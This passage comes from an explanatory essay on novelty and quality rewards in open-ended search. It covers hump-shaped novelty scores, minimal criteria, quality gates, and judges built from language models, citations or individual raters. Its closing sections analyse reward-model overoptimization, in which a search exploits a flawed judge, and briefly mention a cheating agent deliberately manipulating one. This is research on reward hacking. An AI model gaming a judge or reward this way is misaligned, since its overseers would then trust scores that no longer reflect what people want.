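Because the two maximums are equal, interest never falls below zero, and the strangest items score about as low as exact copies. A designer who wants to punish strangeness can raise P_max. With P_max at 1.5, an item with a novelty of 0.9 scores −0.32, while the peak moves only from 0.5 to about 0.47.

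Wu describes how Kathryn Merrick and Mary Lou Maher reused the idea in computer-game characters. The characters earned a hump-shaped reward for events in the game, where an event was any change from one moment to the next. They learned from this reward through ordinary reinforcement learning, which was meant to make their behaviour more varied. *The Digital Clockwork Muse* (2001) put several novelty-seeking agents together, let them send each other interesting artworks, and examined what happened when they searched for different degrees of novelty. This setup is a more natural way to represent an audience with mixed tastes than a single agent with one preferred degree of novelty.

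Someone has to decide where the peak goes in all of these systems, and the right place depends on the distance measure. Suppose a new story differs from its neighbours by 0.3 on every feature. With two features, the distance is 0.42 and the hump above gives a score of 0.72. With eight features, the distance is 0.85 and the score is 0.18. The story is no stranger on any feature than before, but the designer has moved it down the far side of the hump by describing it in more detail.

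The hump also doesn't measure whether an item is any good. Saunders writes in the thesis *Curious Design Agents and Artificial Creativity* that a creative product should be both useful and novel, but concentrates on novelty because much earlier work had already gone into recognizing usefulness. Used alone, the hump gives a brilliant story and a page of gibberish the same score of 0.76 if both are 0.5 away from the archive.

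### A test with generated clothes

Sbai, Elhoseiny and colleagues (2018), in *Design Inspiration from Generative Networks*, made an early attempt to check the hump against human taste. They trained 21 versions of an image generator on about 4,000 photographs of clothes. Most versions were also trained with a reward for clothes whose shape or texture a classifier could not place in a known category. Novelty was again a nearest-neighbour score, the average distance from a generated image to the ten most similar training photographs, using features from an image-recognition network. People then rated 800 images from each version on a scale of 1 to 5, with five ratings per image.

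When Sbai and colleagues plotted liking against distance from the training photographs, it tended to rise and then fall. The closest version, at an average distance of 12.3, had a mean rating of 3.39. The best-liked version, at 13.1, got 3.78. The most distant, at 14.2, got 3.22, the second-lowest rating of all.

Sbai and colleagues read this as the Wundt curve, but the falling side probably has another cause. They acknowledge that a large distance can mean a botched image as well as an original one. When they asked people how novel the shapes looked, the most distant version got the lowest score of all 21, and the best-liked version got the highest. So people may have disliked the distant images because they were badly made, while the novelty they could see went along with liking.

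Each point in the plot also represents a whole version of the generator, and the versions differed in more than novelty. The evidence from separate groups of images is mixed. A set selected for being close to the training photographs was the most popular, yet in a random sample, distance from those photographs correlated positively with liking (0.46). Average brightness had a slightly stronger correlation (0.48). A designer who had scored images with a hump-shaped function of this distance would have excluded the bad images for the wrong reason, and might have excluded good ones too.

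### A hump that nobody drew

A reward for learning progress produces a hump without anyone having to assume one. The search includes a model that tries to predict each item and learns from it. The reward is the resulting drop in prediction error:

learning progress = error before learning − error after learning

Suppose a search over sounds rewards the drop in a model's prediction error after it learns from each sound. For a jingle the model already knows, the error is 0.02 both before and after, so the reward is zero. For a new melody with a pattern, the error might fall from 0.60 to 0.45, for a reward of 0.15. For pure static, the error stays at 0.90, so the reward is again zero. A search that rewarded prediction error itself would rank the static first and stay with it indefinitely. According to Wu, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed both kinds of reward in 1991.

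Information gain works similarly. It measures how far an observation changes the model's probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities before and after. A coin known to be fair is as unpredictable as a coin can be, but another toss doesn't change the model's probabilities, so the gain is zero. Wu notes that the gain is low both for what the model has learned well and for what can't be learned.

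A careless version can still reward noise. If the program compares each error with the previous one, an agent can turn from the static (error 0.90) to a blank wall (error 0.05) and appear to have made large progress. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan therefore compared errors between similar situations, so that the agent gets credit for static only if it has become better at predicting static.

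Measurement error can also distort the reward. Suppose the measured error on static alternates between 0.93 and 0.88. If the program subtracts rises from falls, the total reward never exceeds 0.05. If it counts only the falls, it gives a reward of 0.05 on every second measurement forever.

Learning progress also requires the search to keep training a predictor, which the simple hump does not. The hump it produces fits that predictor rather than a human audience. A large model may learn a melody at once, so the reward for it drops to zero while people are still enjoying it. The reward may also be zero for a pattern that people hear easily but the model can't represent.

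### A minimal criterion

A minimal criterion replaces the smooth hump with a test:

score(x) = n(x) if x passes, and 0 if it fails

In 2010 Lehman and Stanley added such a test to novelty search, deliberately setting a limit like the one the maze's outer walls had happened to provide. In two maze experiments, the new version found solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or a search that rewarded closeness to the goal.

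Any yes-or-no question can serve as the test. A story search could require a judge's quality score of at least 0.5. It could also require n to stay below 0.7, which is the simplest kind of ceiling on novelty.

If the test measures only quality, novelty has no limit among the items that pass. The search then favours the strangest item the judge will accept, so a story that barely passes ranks above a superb one that is slightly less strange. Every error the judge makes in favour of a strange item is therefore damaging.

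If a test is so hard that nothing passes, every item scores zero and the search has nothing to guide it. A hard test can also reject stepping stones. For example, a clumsy first attempt at a new kind of story may fail even though its tenth revision would have been excellent. A quality test therefore partly brings back the problem that novelty search was meant to avoid.

Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, dropped the novelty score. They evolved mazes and maze-solving agents together. An agent had to solve a maze to reproduce, and a maze had to be solvable by some agent. A single run produced a wide variety of mazes and solutions. The test helps here because it adapts as the agents get better, and because the program can check whether an agent has solved a maze, which is much easier than checking whether people will accept a story.

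### Adding novelty to quality

The weighted sum is probably the easiest rule to write down. If q is quality and λ is the weight on novelty:

score(x) = q(x) + λ · n(x)

It rewards quality at every level, so the search always has a signal. But the designer has to choose λ, which sets how much novelty makes up for a loss of quality. When λ is 1, a story that loses 0.4 in quality can make up for it by gaining 0.4 in novelty.

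That trade sets no minimum on quality. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.1. A worthless item with novelty above 10 then outscores an item of quality 1 that duplicates something in the archive. In many spaces distance can't get that large, so a small λ is safe. In other spaces, lowering λ only delays the point at which worthless items start to win. Rescaling distance to run from 0 to 1 helps, but if the program divides by the largest distance seen so far, one very distant item shrinks the novelty of everything else.

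A designer can avoid choosing λ by treating novelty and quality as separate objectives, an option that Canaan and colleagues mention. The search then keeps every item that no other item beats on both. The most novel item still always survives, however bad it is, because no other item beats it on novelty.

### Paying for diversity only above a threshold

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) combines a quality score with a hard condition. Its method, MoDA, trains a language model to give varied answers to the same question. During training the model answers each question six times, under instructions that differ only in a number ("You are role 1", and so on). Each answer i then earns:

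reward = λ_q · quality + λ_d · gate · diversity + penalties

The terms work as follows.

- **Threshold.** Before training, the original model answers the question five times and a reward model scores the answers. The threshold is τ = s_min + α(s_max − s_mean), where the three s terms are the lowest, highest and average of those scores.
- **Quality.** An answer with score s earns μ · tanh((s − τ)/σ), where σ = γ(s_mean − s_min + ε) and ε is a tiny constant. The term is positive above the threshold and negative below it, and tanh keeps it between −μ and μ.
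- **Gate.** This is 1 if s is at least τ and 0 otherwise.
- **Diversity.** This is the distance from the answer to the most similar of the other five, measured as (1 − cosine similarity)/2 between numerical representations of the texts.
- **Penalties.** The model loses reward for excessive length, for answering in the wrong language, and for bad formatting or mentioning its role number. These discourage cheap ways of looking different.

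The weights are λ_q = 1 for quality and λ_d = 100 for diversity, so diversity decides almost everything once an answer is above the threshold. Suppose the original model's five answers scored 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. With α at 0.5 and γ and μ at 1, the threshold is 3 and σ is about 2. A new answer that scores 5 gets 0.76 for quality, and one that scores 9, far better than anything the original model wrote, gets 0.995. An increase of just 0.0023 in diversity would make up for that difference of about 0.23.

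Below the threshold, better answers still get more reward, so the model can learn even from a set of six failures, which it can't do under the plain minimal criterion. But an answer with a diversity of 0.1 gains 10 points of reward when its score reaches the threshold of 3, so small errors by the reward model near the threshold can change the reward a lot.

The threshold also depends on what the original model happened to write. If its five answers scored 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12, the average would still be 4, but one lucky answer would raise the threshold to 6. If all five were terrible, a new answer could pass by being only slightly better. The gate therefore tests how an answer compares with the original model's answers, and people might still reject one that passes.

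*Forty Shades of Blue* compared the gate with weighted sums and with rewards for quality alone or diversity alone. The accuracy figures below are averages over seven standard tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge. The model answered these tests under its numbered roles. Diversity is the average distance between answers to open-ended questions.

| Reward | Accuracy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
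| Quality only | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity only | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Weighted sum, weight 1 | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Weighted sum, weight 10 | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Weighted sum, weight 100 | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| Gate, weight 100 | 71.6% | 0.257 |

The weighted sum stopped producing useful answers somewhere between a weight of 1 and a weight of 10, while the gate still produced them at a weight of 100. This is strong evidence that the gate is less sensitive to the choice of weight, but weaker evidence that it gives better results than a well-chosen sum. At a weight of 1, the sum was within four points of the gate's accuracy and had most of the gate's diversity, and nobody tried a weight of 2 or 3.

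After longer training, the gated model's diversity on the open-ended questions reached 0.482, compared with 0.132 for the original model. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, it gave 40 different shades, more than twice as many as the original. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model answered *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The trained model gave six different titles, but four of them were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. All four are real novels, but they probably don't all appear often on such lists, and the model's answers seem to be starting to converge on titles containing "night".

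Quality sometimes fell too. When the model reasoned before answering, its diversity on NoveltyBench, a test of varied writing, rose from 0.26 to 0.80, but its quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. This is probably partly because the reward model behind the gate favours wordy answers, as *Forty Shades of Blue* acknowledges. For open-ended chat, the paper measures quality by accuracy on the seven standard tests, which can't show whether people would like the varied answers.

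MoDA has no archive. It compares each answer only with the five others in its group, so it rewards six answers that differ from each other even if the model has given the same six before. To use the gate for open-ended search, a designer would have to replace those five answers with items from an archive.

### Three stories, four rules

A small example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A story search has to pick one of three candidates to build on. The judge's quality score q runs from 0 to 1, and both the minimal criterion and the gate require a q of at least 0.5. The weighted sum and the gate both use a weight of 1 to keep the comparison fair, so the gated score is q plus n for stories that pass and q for those that don't. The hump is the one worked out above.

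| Story | Novelty | Quality | Hump | Minimal criterion | Weighted sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A polished spy story | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 1.15 | **1.15** |
| A spy story told by a parrot | 0.5 | 0.55 | **0.76** | **0.50** | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| A spy story in scrambled sentences | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0 | **1.35** | 0.45 |

The weighted sum picks the scrambled story because its novelty outweighs its poor quality. The gate does not count that novelty, so it picks the polished story. The hump picks the parrot story because the hump happens to peak at 0.5. The minimal criterion also picks the parrot story, because it is the most novel story that passes.

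These last two would give different results if the judge gave the parrot story 0.1 instead of 0.55. The hump would still pick it, because its score doesn't depend on quality, but the minimal criterion would reject it and pick the polished story.

The outcome also depends on the weight λ. If λ is below about 0.67, the weighted sum switches to the polished story, as the gate does. If λ is above 1.5, the gate switches to the parrot (with its original quality of 0.55), as the minimal criterion does. At the weight of 100 used in *Forty Shades of Blue*, a gate is in effect a minimal criterion that still gives the search some guidance when items fail. A search that kept every story that no other story beats on both novelty and quality would keep all three.

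### When the two limits disagree

The hump limits how far an item is from past items. A judge, whether it works through a criterion, a sum or a gate, is supposed to keep out items that people wouldn't accept. Canaan and colleagues similarly distinguish interestingness from value. Interestingness depends only on novelty and perhaps the agent's internal state. They imagine a space probe looking for ore that predicts plenty in one region and little in another, and is wrong about both. The probe may learn as much from one surprise as from the other, but only the region that turns out to have ore is worth mining.

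A limit on distance can reject things that everyone would accept. In an archive full of horror stories, an ordinary romance might score 0.9 for novelty and get almost no reward from the hump, even though readers have met thousands of romances and the story is unusual only compared with the archive. The limit can also let through a story that no publisher would take. Changing a single name could turn a harmless spy story into a libel against a real politician while hardly changing the distance.

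Distance limits also restrict each step but not the total distance travelled. Suppose that items lie along a line, the archive starts with one item at 0, and novelty is the distance to the single nearest neighbour. The search adds an item at 0.5, then one at 1.0, then one at 1.5. Each is exactly 0.5 from its nearest neighbour and earns the maximum of 0.76. After 20 steps the search has reached 10, although a single jump there from 0 would have earned almost nothing. If people's acceptance ends at 3, the hump does not reflect that limit.

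A designer can apply both limits, for example by multiplying the hump by the judge's pass-or-fail verdict. That would catch the libel if the judge detects it, and would stop the walk at 3 if the judge is still reliable there. It would still lose the romance, because adding a second limit can only exclude more items. The designer could let the judge override the hump in such cases, but that works only if the judge is right about items unlike any the search has produced before.

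Another option is to measure distance from a fixed set of items that people have checked, as Sbai and colleagues did with their training photographs, instead of from a growing archive. If the search drifts away from the checked set in many small steps, the score then reflects the full distance. However, this also limits how far the search can go. With the hump above, anything more than 1.0 away from the checked set earns less than 0.05, even if it is a good story, so the search can go further only if people check more items.

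## How a judge learns what people will accept

A minimal criterion, a weighted sum and a gate all need a judge's verdict on every item. Engineers build the judge from a record of human opinion, such as the text a language model has learned from, answers to simple questions, citation counts or one person's ratings. Each record leaves something out, and the judge is likely to be unreliable on whatever is missing.

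### Asking a language model

The easiest judge to build needs no new human data. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) prompted a language model to choose interesting tasks for an agent that was learning to play a game. A reward for learning progress doesn't distinguish useful skills from pointless variations, so an agent trained on that reward alone could keep learning to rearrange silverware in slightly new ways forever. They argue that language models have picked up a sense of what people find interesting, because people write about what interests and bores them.

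The prompt describes the game, gives a few examples of good choices and lists the tasks the agent already does well. The model then labels each of the other tasks interesting or boring. The program weights each task by the agent's recent progress on it, then multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001. If the agent were making equal progress on 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones, this would cut the share of its practice spent on boring tasks from 86% to 0.6%.

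Zhang and colleagues used those numbers of tasks in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and added 1,023 tasks that the agent always fails. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. The agent learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks with the judge, 9 with learning progress alone, and 3 with random practice. In a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, the agent learned 13 tasks when GPT-4 proposed them, and 2 when it used learning progress on randomly generated tasks.

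The judge helped the agent learn, but no human raters took part. Zhang and colleagues themselves decided that "collect wood" was interesting and that collecting two to ten pieces of wood was boring. In further tests, the model classified "gather wood" as a copy of "collect wood". Most people would probably agree about such cases, so the experiments mainly show that a language model can detect repetition.

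Prompted models do less well where people disagree. *A Matter of Interest*, a 2025 comparison of human and model ratings of mathematics problems, found that the models generally failed to reproduce the spread of human opinion. An engineer also can't look up whose opinions a prompted model has averaged. This matters if the audience contains groups with opposite tastes, as in some of the experiments on patterns and music.

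The wording of the question matters too. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) asked people and GPT-4o whether images were interesting. They mostly agreed, but almost all the images they agreed on were ones they called interesting. Two raters who each said yes to 95% of images at random would agree 90.5% of the time, even if they had no taste in common. A yes-or-no question like this would therefore make a poor filter even when agreement is high.

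### Learning which differences people notice

Comparisons avoid this problem, because a person can't say yes to everything. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, used comparisons to learn a measure of difference. A person sees three items and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. A model converts each item into a few numbers, z, and training adjusts the model until the distances between items match the answers. If the person says that the second item is closer, the training loss is:

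loss = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

D is distance, and m is the margin by which the second item should be closer to the first than the third is. If m is 0.05, and the second and third items are 0.4 and 0.3 away from the first, the loss is 0.15, so training pulls the second item closer and pushes the third away. The loss is zero once the third item is at least 0.05 further away than the second.

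The learned numbers become the axes of the archive's grid. They serve the same purpose as the romance–horror axis in the spy-story system, but nobody has to think of them in advance.

A search soon finds items unlike the random ones the model first learned from, so Ding and colleagues collected new comparisons from the growing archive, retrained the model and rebuilt the grid. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach as many positions as possible. The search covered 77% of the positions with these updates, compared with 63% when the model learned only once, from random items, and 80% when the search was given the true positions.

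This is good evidence that a measure learned once can become outdated as the search moves. However, a program supplied the "human" answers by calculating which positions were closer, so they were always consistent, which real people's answers would not be.

For pictures, the answers came from a model trained on human judgments of similarity. In a blind study, 58% of responses favoured the resulting sets of pictures, and 32% favoured the baseline, which generated the same number of pictures and kept those that best matched the prompt.

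When people compare three items for similarity, they don't say whether they want any of them. They can see clear differences between three repellent pictures. A search can therefore use this kind of model to measure what is new to people, but it needs another judge to decide what is acceptable. The quality score in the picture experiment didn't measure acceptance either, because it came from a model that measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

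### Citations as a sign of approval

An engineer can use what a community has already done instead of asking people questions. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, treated citations as a sign of scientific approval. From 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, they made 720,341 pairs, each matching two papers from the same subfield with similar dates. They showed a language model the titles and abstracts of each pair and rewarded it for naming the paper with more citations.

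On 1,000 test pairs, the best version of this judge was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much stronger general model, got 81.6%. The judge saw each pair in both orders and had to choose the correct paper both times, so guessing independently each time would score 25%. The judge did equally well on papers from 2025. Training also helped on pairs linked to the same academic, so the judge was probably not just detecting famous authors or departments.

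To use the judge in a search, Tong and colleagues had a second model read a paper and write eight ideas for follow-up research. The judge compared all 28 pairs of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of its seven comparisons that it won. This reward includes no limit on what people will accept, because an idea that beats the other seven earns the full reward of 1 even if all eight are bad.

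The judge's training data also excluded close pairs. Tong and colleagues kept a training pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. The main test required a difference of at least 32 and at least 50%. A paper with 100 citations against one with 60 could therefore appear in training but not in the test, and 100 against 75 could appear in neither. These thresholds remove pairs in which the winner may just have been lucky, but they also mean that the 82.7% was measured on fairly clear cases. Eight ideas from one model about one paper are likely to be much closer than these pairs.

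The judge learned from citations, so it had no examples of ideas that researchers considered but dropped before writing a paper. Unfamiliar fields are also a problem. On biology preprints, the best version scored 70.6%, while the smaller version, which Tong and colleagues used to train the idea generator, scored only 56.3%.

A further error comes from counting citations too early. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers get few citations at first and become influential later. A judge trained on early counts will learn to give such papers low scores, and they may include some of the most novel work.

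One partial remedy is to use later evidence to correct the judge during training. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a "teacher" model evidence of what happened after researchers made a proposal, such as results, follow-up work and citations. The teacher used this evidence to find mistakes in the judge's written instructions and revise them. A revision might, for example, require more evidence before the judge gives a high score for novelty. The finished judge uses only information that was available when the proposal was made.

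In one test, this judge matched the reference answers on 67% of pairs, compared with 53% when the teacher had no later evidence. But the panel of language models that wrote the reference answers had also seen the later evidence. The test therefore shows that hindsight can improve a judge's instructions, but not that the judge predicted what researchers came to think.

### One researcher's taste

Citations add up the choices of many readers, who may want different things. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, built a separate judge for each researcher instead. Two PhD researchers rated 2,000 research ideas, five for each of 400 requests, from −2 to 2. Three language models rated the same ideas on a more detailed scale. Gu and colleagues trained one judge on each rater's scores for 320 of the requests, then tested it on pairs of ideas from the other 80. The table gives the share of pairs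 that each judge put in the right order, leaving out one of the language models:

| Ratings to predict | Judge trained on PhD 1 | Judge trained on PhD 2 | Judge trained on GPT-5.6 Terra | Judge trained on Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | **76.6%** | 74.7% | 67.1% | 54.4% |
| PhD 2 | 74.6% | **80.0%** | 62.0% | 45.8% |
| Terra | 67.3% | 59.9% | **77.4%** | 76.8% |
| Haiku | 71.7% | 60.0% | 82.7% | **91.7%** |

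Guessing would get about 50%, so the judge trained on Haiku's ratings was slightly worse than guessing at predicting PhD 2. The judges trained on language models also read a literature review, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a designer who replaces human ratings with a language model's could end up with a very accurate judge of the wrong taste. (Gu and colleagues used the same 80 requests to decide when to stop training, so all the bold figures are probably a little high.)

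Each judge then guides the training of a small idea-writing model. Before the judge scores an idea, another model rewrites it in plain language and removes claims such as "revolutionary", so that persuasive wording earns nothing. The reward is:

reward = taste score − five quality penalties − format and length penalties

A separate, general-purpose quality judge sets the five penalties, each from 0 to 1, for misrepresenting earlier work, lack of novelty, infeasibility, insignificance and incoherence.

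PhD 1 preferred ideas from the model trained for them over ideas from GPT-4.1 in 19 of 30 blind comparisons, and PhD 2 did so in 17 of 30. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since coin tosses would produce at least 36 wins out of 60 about 8% of the time. The evidence for the rewriting step is similar. Terra preferred the full system to one without rewriting in 45 of 76 pairs, and chance alone would produce at least that many wins about 7% of the time.

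Collecting 2,000 ratings from every user is rarely practical. Fan and colleagues tried to learn a researcher's taste from 15 comparisons, starting from a judge of average taste. Two of their seven quantum researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, so there were individual tastes to learn. But the personal judges scored only slightly higher on average than the average judge alone, 0.693 compared with 0.680. With ten test pairs per researcher, that is a difference of about one pair out of all 70. When Fan and colleagues started from Tong and colleagues' citation judge instead, the score fell to 0.644, so 15 comparisons were not enough to remove the starting judge's influence.

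Even a perfect model of these ratings would predict only first impressions, because the raters read short descriptions of studies nobody had carried out. Rewriting those descriptions in plain language can't reveal that an appealing experiment won't work. Fan and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models' overall judgments of ideas did not always predict the quality of the finished research.

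Experienced researchers don't fully agree on first impressions either. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, let researchers discuss their disagreements, and kept only the preferences the researchers felt strongly about. Estimated human agreement was still only 77%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 model reached 60%.

### Why test accuracy can mislead

Most of the accuracy figures above come from pairs chosen without using the judge's score. A search selects items by that score, so it also picks out items that the judge rates highly by mistake.

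Suppose that one story in 100 has a quirk that makes the judge give it the top score, although readers would hate it. The judge ranks all other stories perfectly. A random pair includes a quirky story only about 2% of the time, so the judge's test accuracy is 98%. Now suppose a search writes n stories and keeps the one with the highest score:

| Stories written | 1 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
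| Chance that the winner is a quirky story | 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |

Every column uses the same judge, and only the amount of selection changes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a similar example with five possible outputs. The average true reward starts at 0.31. Choosing the best of n by a flawed score first raises it to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10 as n grows. A designer who tested this judge with a small n would conclude that it worked well.

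A judge that ranks every possible item correctly has no such mistakes to find. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that such a judge is the best possible one for picking one item out of n. It also shows that a perfectly accurate judge can do worse than a less accurate one when the scores are used to train a generator. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the gaps between them. If a judge scores a great story at 0.501 and a poor one at 0.500, its ranking is right, but the generator learns very little from so small a gap.

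The TIGER experiments show that a judge can be accurate on test pairs without being useful for choosing ideas. Terra's judge ordered 77% of test pairs correctly. Gu and colleagues used it to pick the best of eight ideas from an untrained model, then compared its picks with ideas from the fully trained model. Terra preferred the picks in 16 of 76 pairs. Single ideas from the untrained model, with no selection, also won 16 of 76.

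So selection by this judge brought no visible benefit. One possible reason is that the test pairs came from five different language models. A judge can do well on such pairs by recognizing the work of the stronger models, but that doesn't help it choose among eight ideas from the same model.

Removing the quality judge from training hurt the results more than removing the taste judge. Terra preferred the full system in 69 of 76 pairs against the version without the quality judge, and in 51 of 76 against the version without the taste judge. The taste judge was therefore useful as part of the reward, but a poor target without the quality penalties.

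Tong and colleagues' results are harder to interpret, because only language models evaluated the ideas. A panel of three preferred the larger trained generator's ideas to the untrained version's in 81.5% of cases. To support the panel's judgments, they report that it was 84.4% accurate on their citation test. But that test used published papers, while the generator had learned to write ideas that a language-model judge would prefer. The panel also used the same prompt as that judge, so it may make some of the same mistakes.

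A designer can measure accuracy under selection by asking people to judge items that the search has chosen. The result may contradict the usual test. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) retrained a judge of image captions on checked outputs from the generator it was meant to guide. The retrained judge was better at choosing captions but less accurate on the standard benchmark, so a designer who looked only at the benchmark would have rejected it.

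Even a judge that passes this check may not stay reliable. Zhang and colleagues expected their judge to develop faults if someone trained a task generator to get high scores from it, and proposed correcting it with new human feedback as often as needed. Each correction takes human time, so the designer also has to decide which items from the search people should review.

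## When the search exploits the judge

A search that selects items by a judge's score collects overrated items along with good ones. The effect of stricter selection depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes.

### Good items and overrated items

Suppose the judge's score is an item's true quality plus a random error. Both follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 point for quality and 0.5 for error. The variances are then 1 and 0.25, so on average 80% of the amount by which an item outscores the average reflects real quality. An item that scores 2.5 points above average is really about 2 points better than average, and one that scores 5 points above is about 4 points better. The overrating doubles from 0.5 to 1 point, but so does the real lead. Selecting for higher scores therefore always raises quality on average, though by less than it raises the score.

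True quality falls only if overrated items make up a growing share of the top-scoring items, as the quirky stories did in the earlier example.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a more realistic case. If longer answers are always better in a judge's training data, the judge may learn that longer is better. A search can then produce answers longer than any in the training data, and at some length the extra words stop helping while the score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues call this failure "extremal" and the milder loss from random error "regressional".

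### The curve of true reward

To see how the two kinds of failure add up, Gao and colleagues needed far more ratings than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a large reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained much smaller reward models on most of those labels. A language model then wrote n answers to each prompt, and one of the small reward models, acting as the judge, picked the one it scored highest, a method called best-of-n selection.

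The curve uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far selection moves the output away from what the starting model would write. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If d is the square root of this divergence, the true reward, meaning the large model's score, follows:

true reward = d(a − bd)

The true reward is measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average. The constant a sets how fast selection helps at first, and b sets how fast the judge's failures cancel the benefit.

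With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when d is 5. It returns to zero when d is 10, where the chosen answers are no better than random answers from the starting model. The judge's score is still rising at that point. These numbers make the arithmetic easy, but nobody could run the experiment, because a d of 5 requires choosing from about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2. A worse judge, with b = 0.2, would peak within that range:

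| Answers to choose from | d | True reward, b = 0.1 | True reward, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.54 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.84 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 2.04 | 1.22 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.16 | 1.16 |

In the last column, most of the benefit comes from the first 100 answers. The fall after the peak is too gradual for a small human study to detect.

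Reinforcement learning, which trains the model on the judge's scores, followed a different formula, d(a − b log d). It also moved the model much further from where it started. Best-of-n always chooses among the starting model's answers, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model the previous step produced. An archive search builds on its own earlier winners, so in this respect it probably resembles reinforcement learning more.

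The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that Gao and colleagues chose it from data up to n = 1,000 and then used it to predict the results up to 60,000. Larger judges had a smaller b. But all the judges were built the same way as the model that stood in for humans, so they may have shared errors that real people would have noticed. Gao and colleagues expected extremal failure to be the main cause of the decline but did not isolate it. They also warned that their curves might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a judge, as a cheating research agent might.

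### Two humps with different causes

The curve looks like the Wundt curve, the inverted U from psychology, but its horizontal axis shows how hard the search has selected rather than how novel or complex an item is. Its decline comes from the judge's errors. If the judge were perfect, b would be zero and harder selection would always help, though people who like moderate novelty would still dislike very strange stories. A search against a flawed judge could make the stories worse even if readers welcomed every increase in novelty.

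A designer who confuses a search that exploits the judge with readers' dislike of strange stories will probably try the wrong fix. A cap on novelty doesn't help if the search is filling quite ordinary stories with phrases the judge overrates, and a better judge doesn't make readers like strange stories more.

One way to separate the causes is to compare stories of equal measured novelty, some chosen as the best of 10 and others as the best of 10,000. If readers prefer the first group, the judge is the more likely cause, provided the novelty measure is sound.

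### How much the judge's training data helps

Gao and colleagues found that more training data made a judge harder to exploit, but they could not find a simple rule for how much harder. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). The best achievable gain in true reward grows only with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons people have made between pairs of responses.

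The argument starts from a simple model in which each response has its own independent reward. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses. Only a share p of those suit any given prompt, and the data say nothing about the rest. Even someone who made perfect use of the data could therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM responses. If rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most:

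σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

A separate bound, σ√(2K), applies if the KL divergence may not exceed K. The smaller of the two bounds holds, so raising K far beyond log(pM) can't help and may do harm. For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, which means that ten times as many comparisons justify choosing from about ten times as many candidates. (This may be too generous, because the gain that Aouad and colleagues prove to be achievable uses √M in place of M.)

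Real judges generalize from one response to another, which this model rules out, so Aouad and colleagues also ran experiments. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people, and trained judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For the smallest judge, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward. Log M explained almost as much, at 99.0%, while √M explained 80.3% and M explained 57.1%.

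The results therefore show that returns diminish very quickly, though the exact formula is less certain. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 40%. The extra comparisons also came from new prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt throughout, so some of the benefit may come from more varied prompts. A designer who collects more comparisons of the same kind might gain even less.

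A designer can also collect new feedback during the search. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds and retraining the judge before each one. Under their assumptions, this adds bd log k to the true reward, so going from one round to two adds 0.69bd, and going from two to four adds the same amount again. They did not test this, and retraining can only repair the part of the loss that b describes. Aouad and colleagues assume in both their theory and their experiment that people choose the comparisons in advance, so their rule may not apply to feedback on what the search has found.

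### Other shapes

True reward doesn't always rise and then fall when the judge is flawed. A judge that gives every item exactly one point too many, for example, still ranks the items perfectly, so selection does no harm, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out. The paper cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, which found that true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

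The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports instead that a rise followed by a decline is inevitable for a broad class of best-of-n and similar methods. Both accounts can be right if the class excludes judges with harmless errors. A designer can't tell from the judge's flaws alone whether there will be a peak or where it will be.

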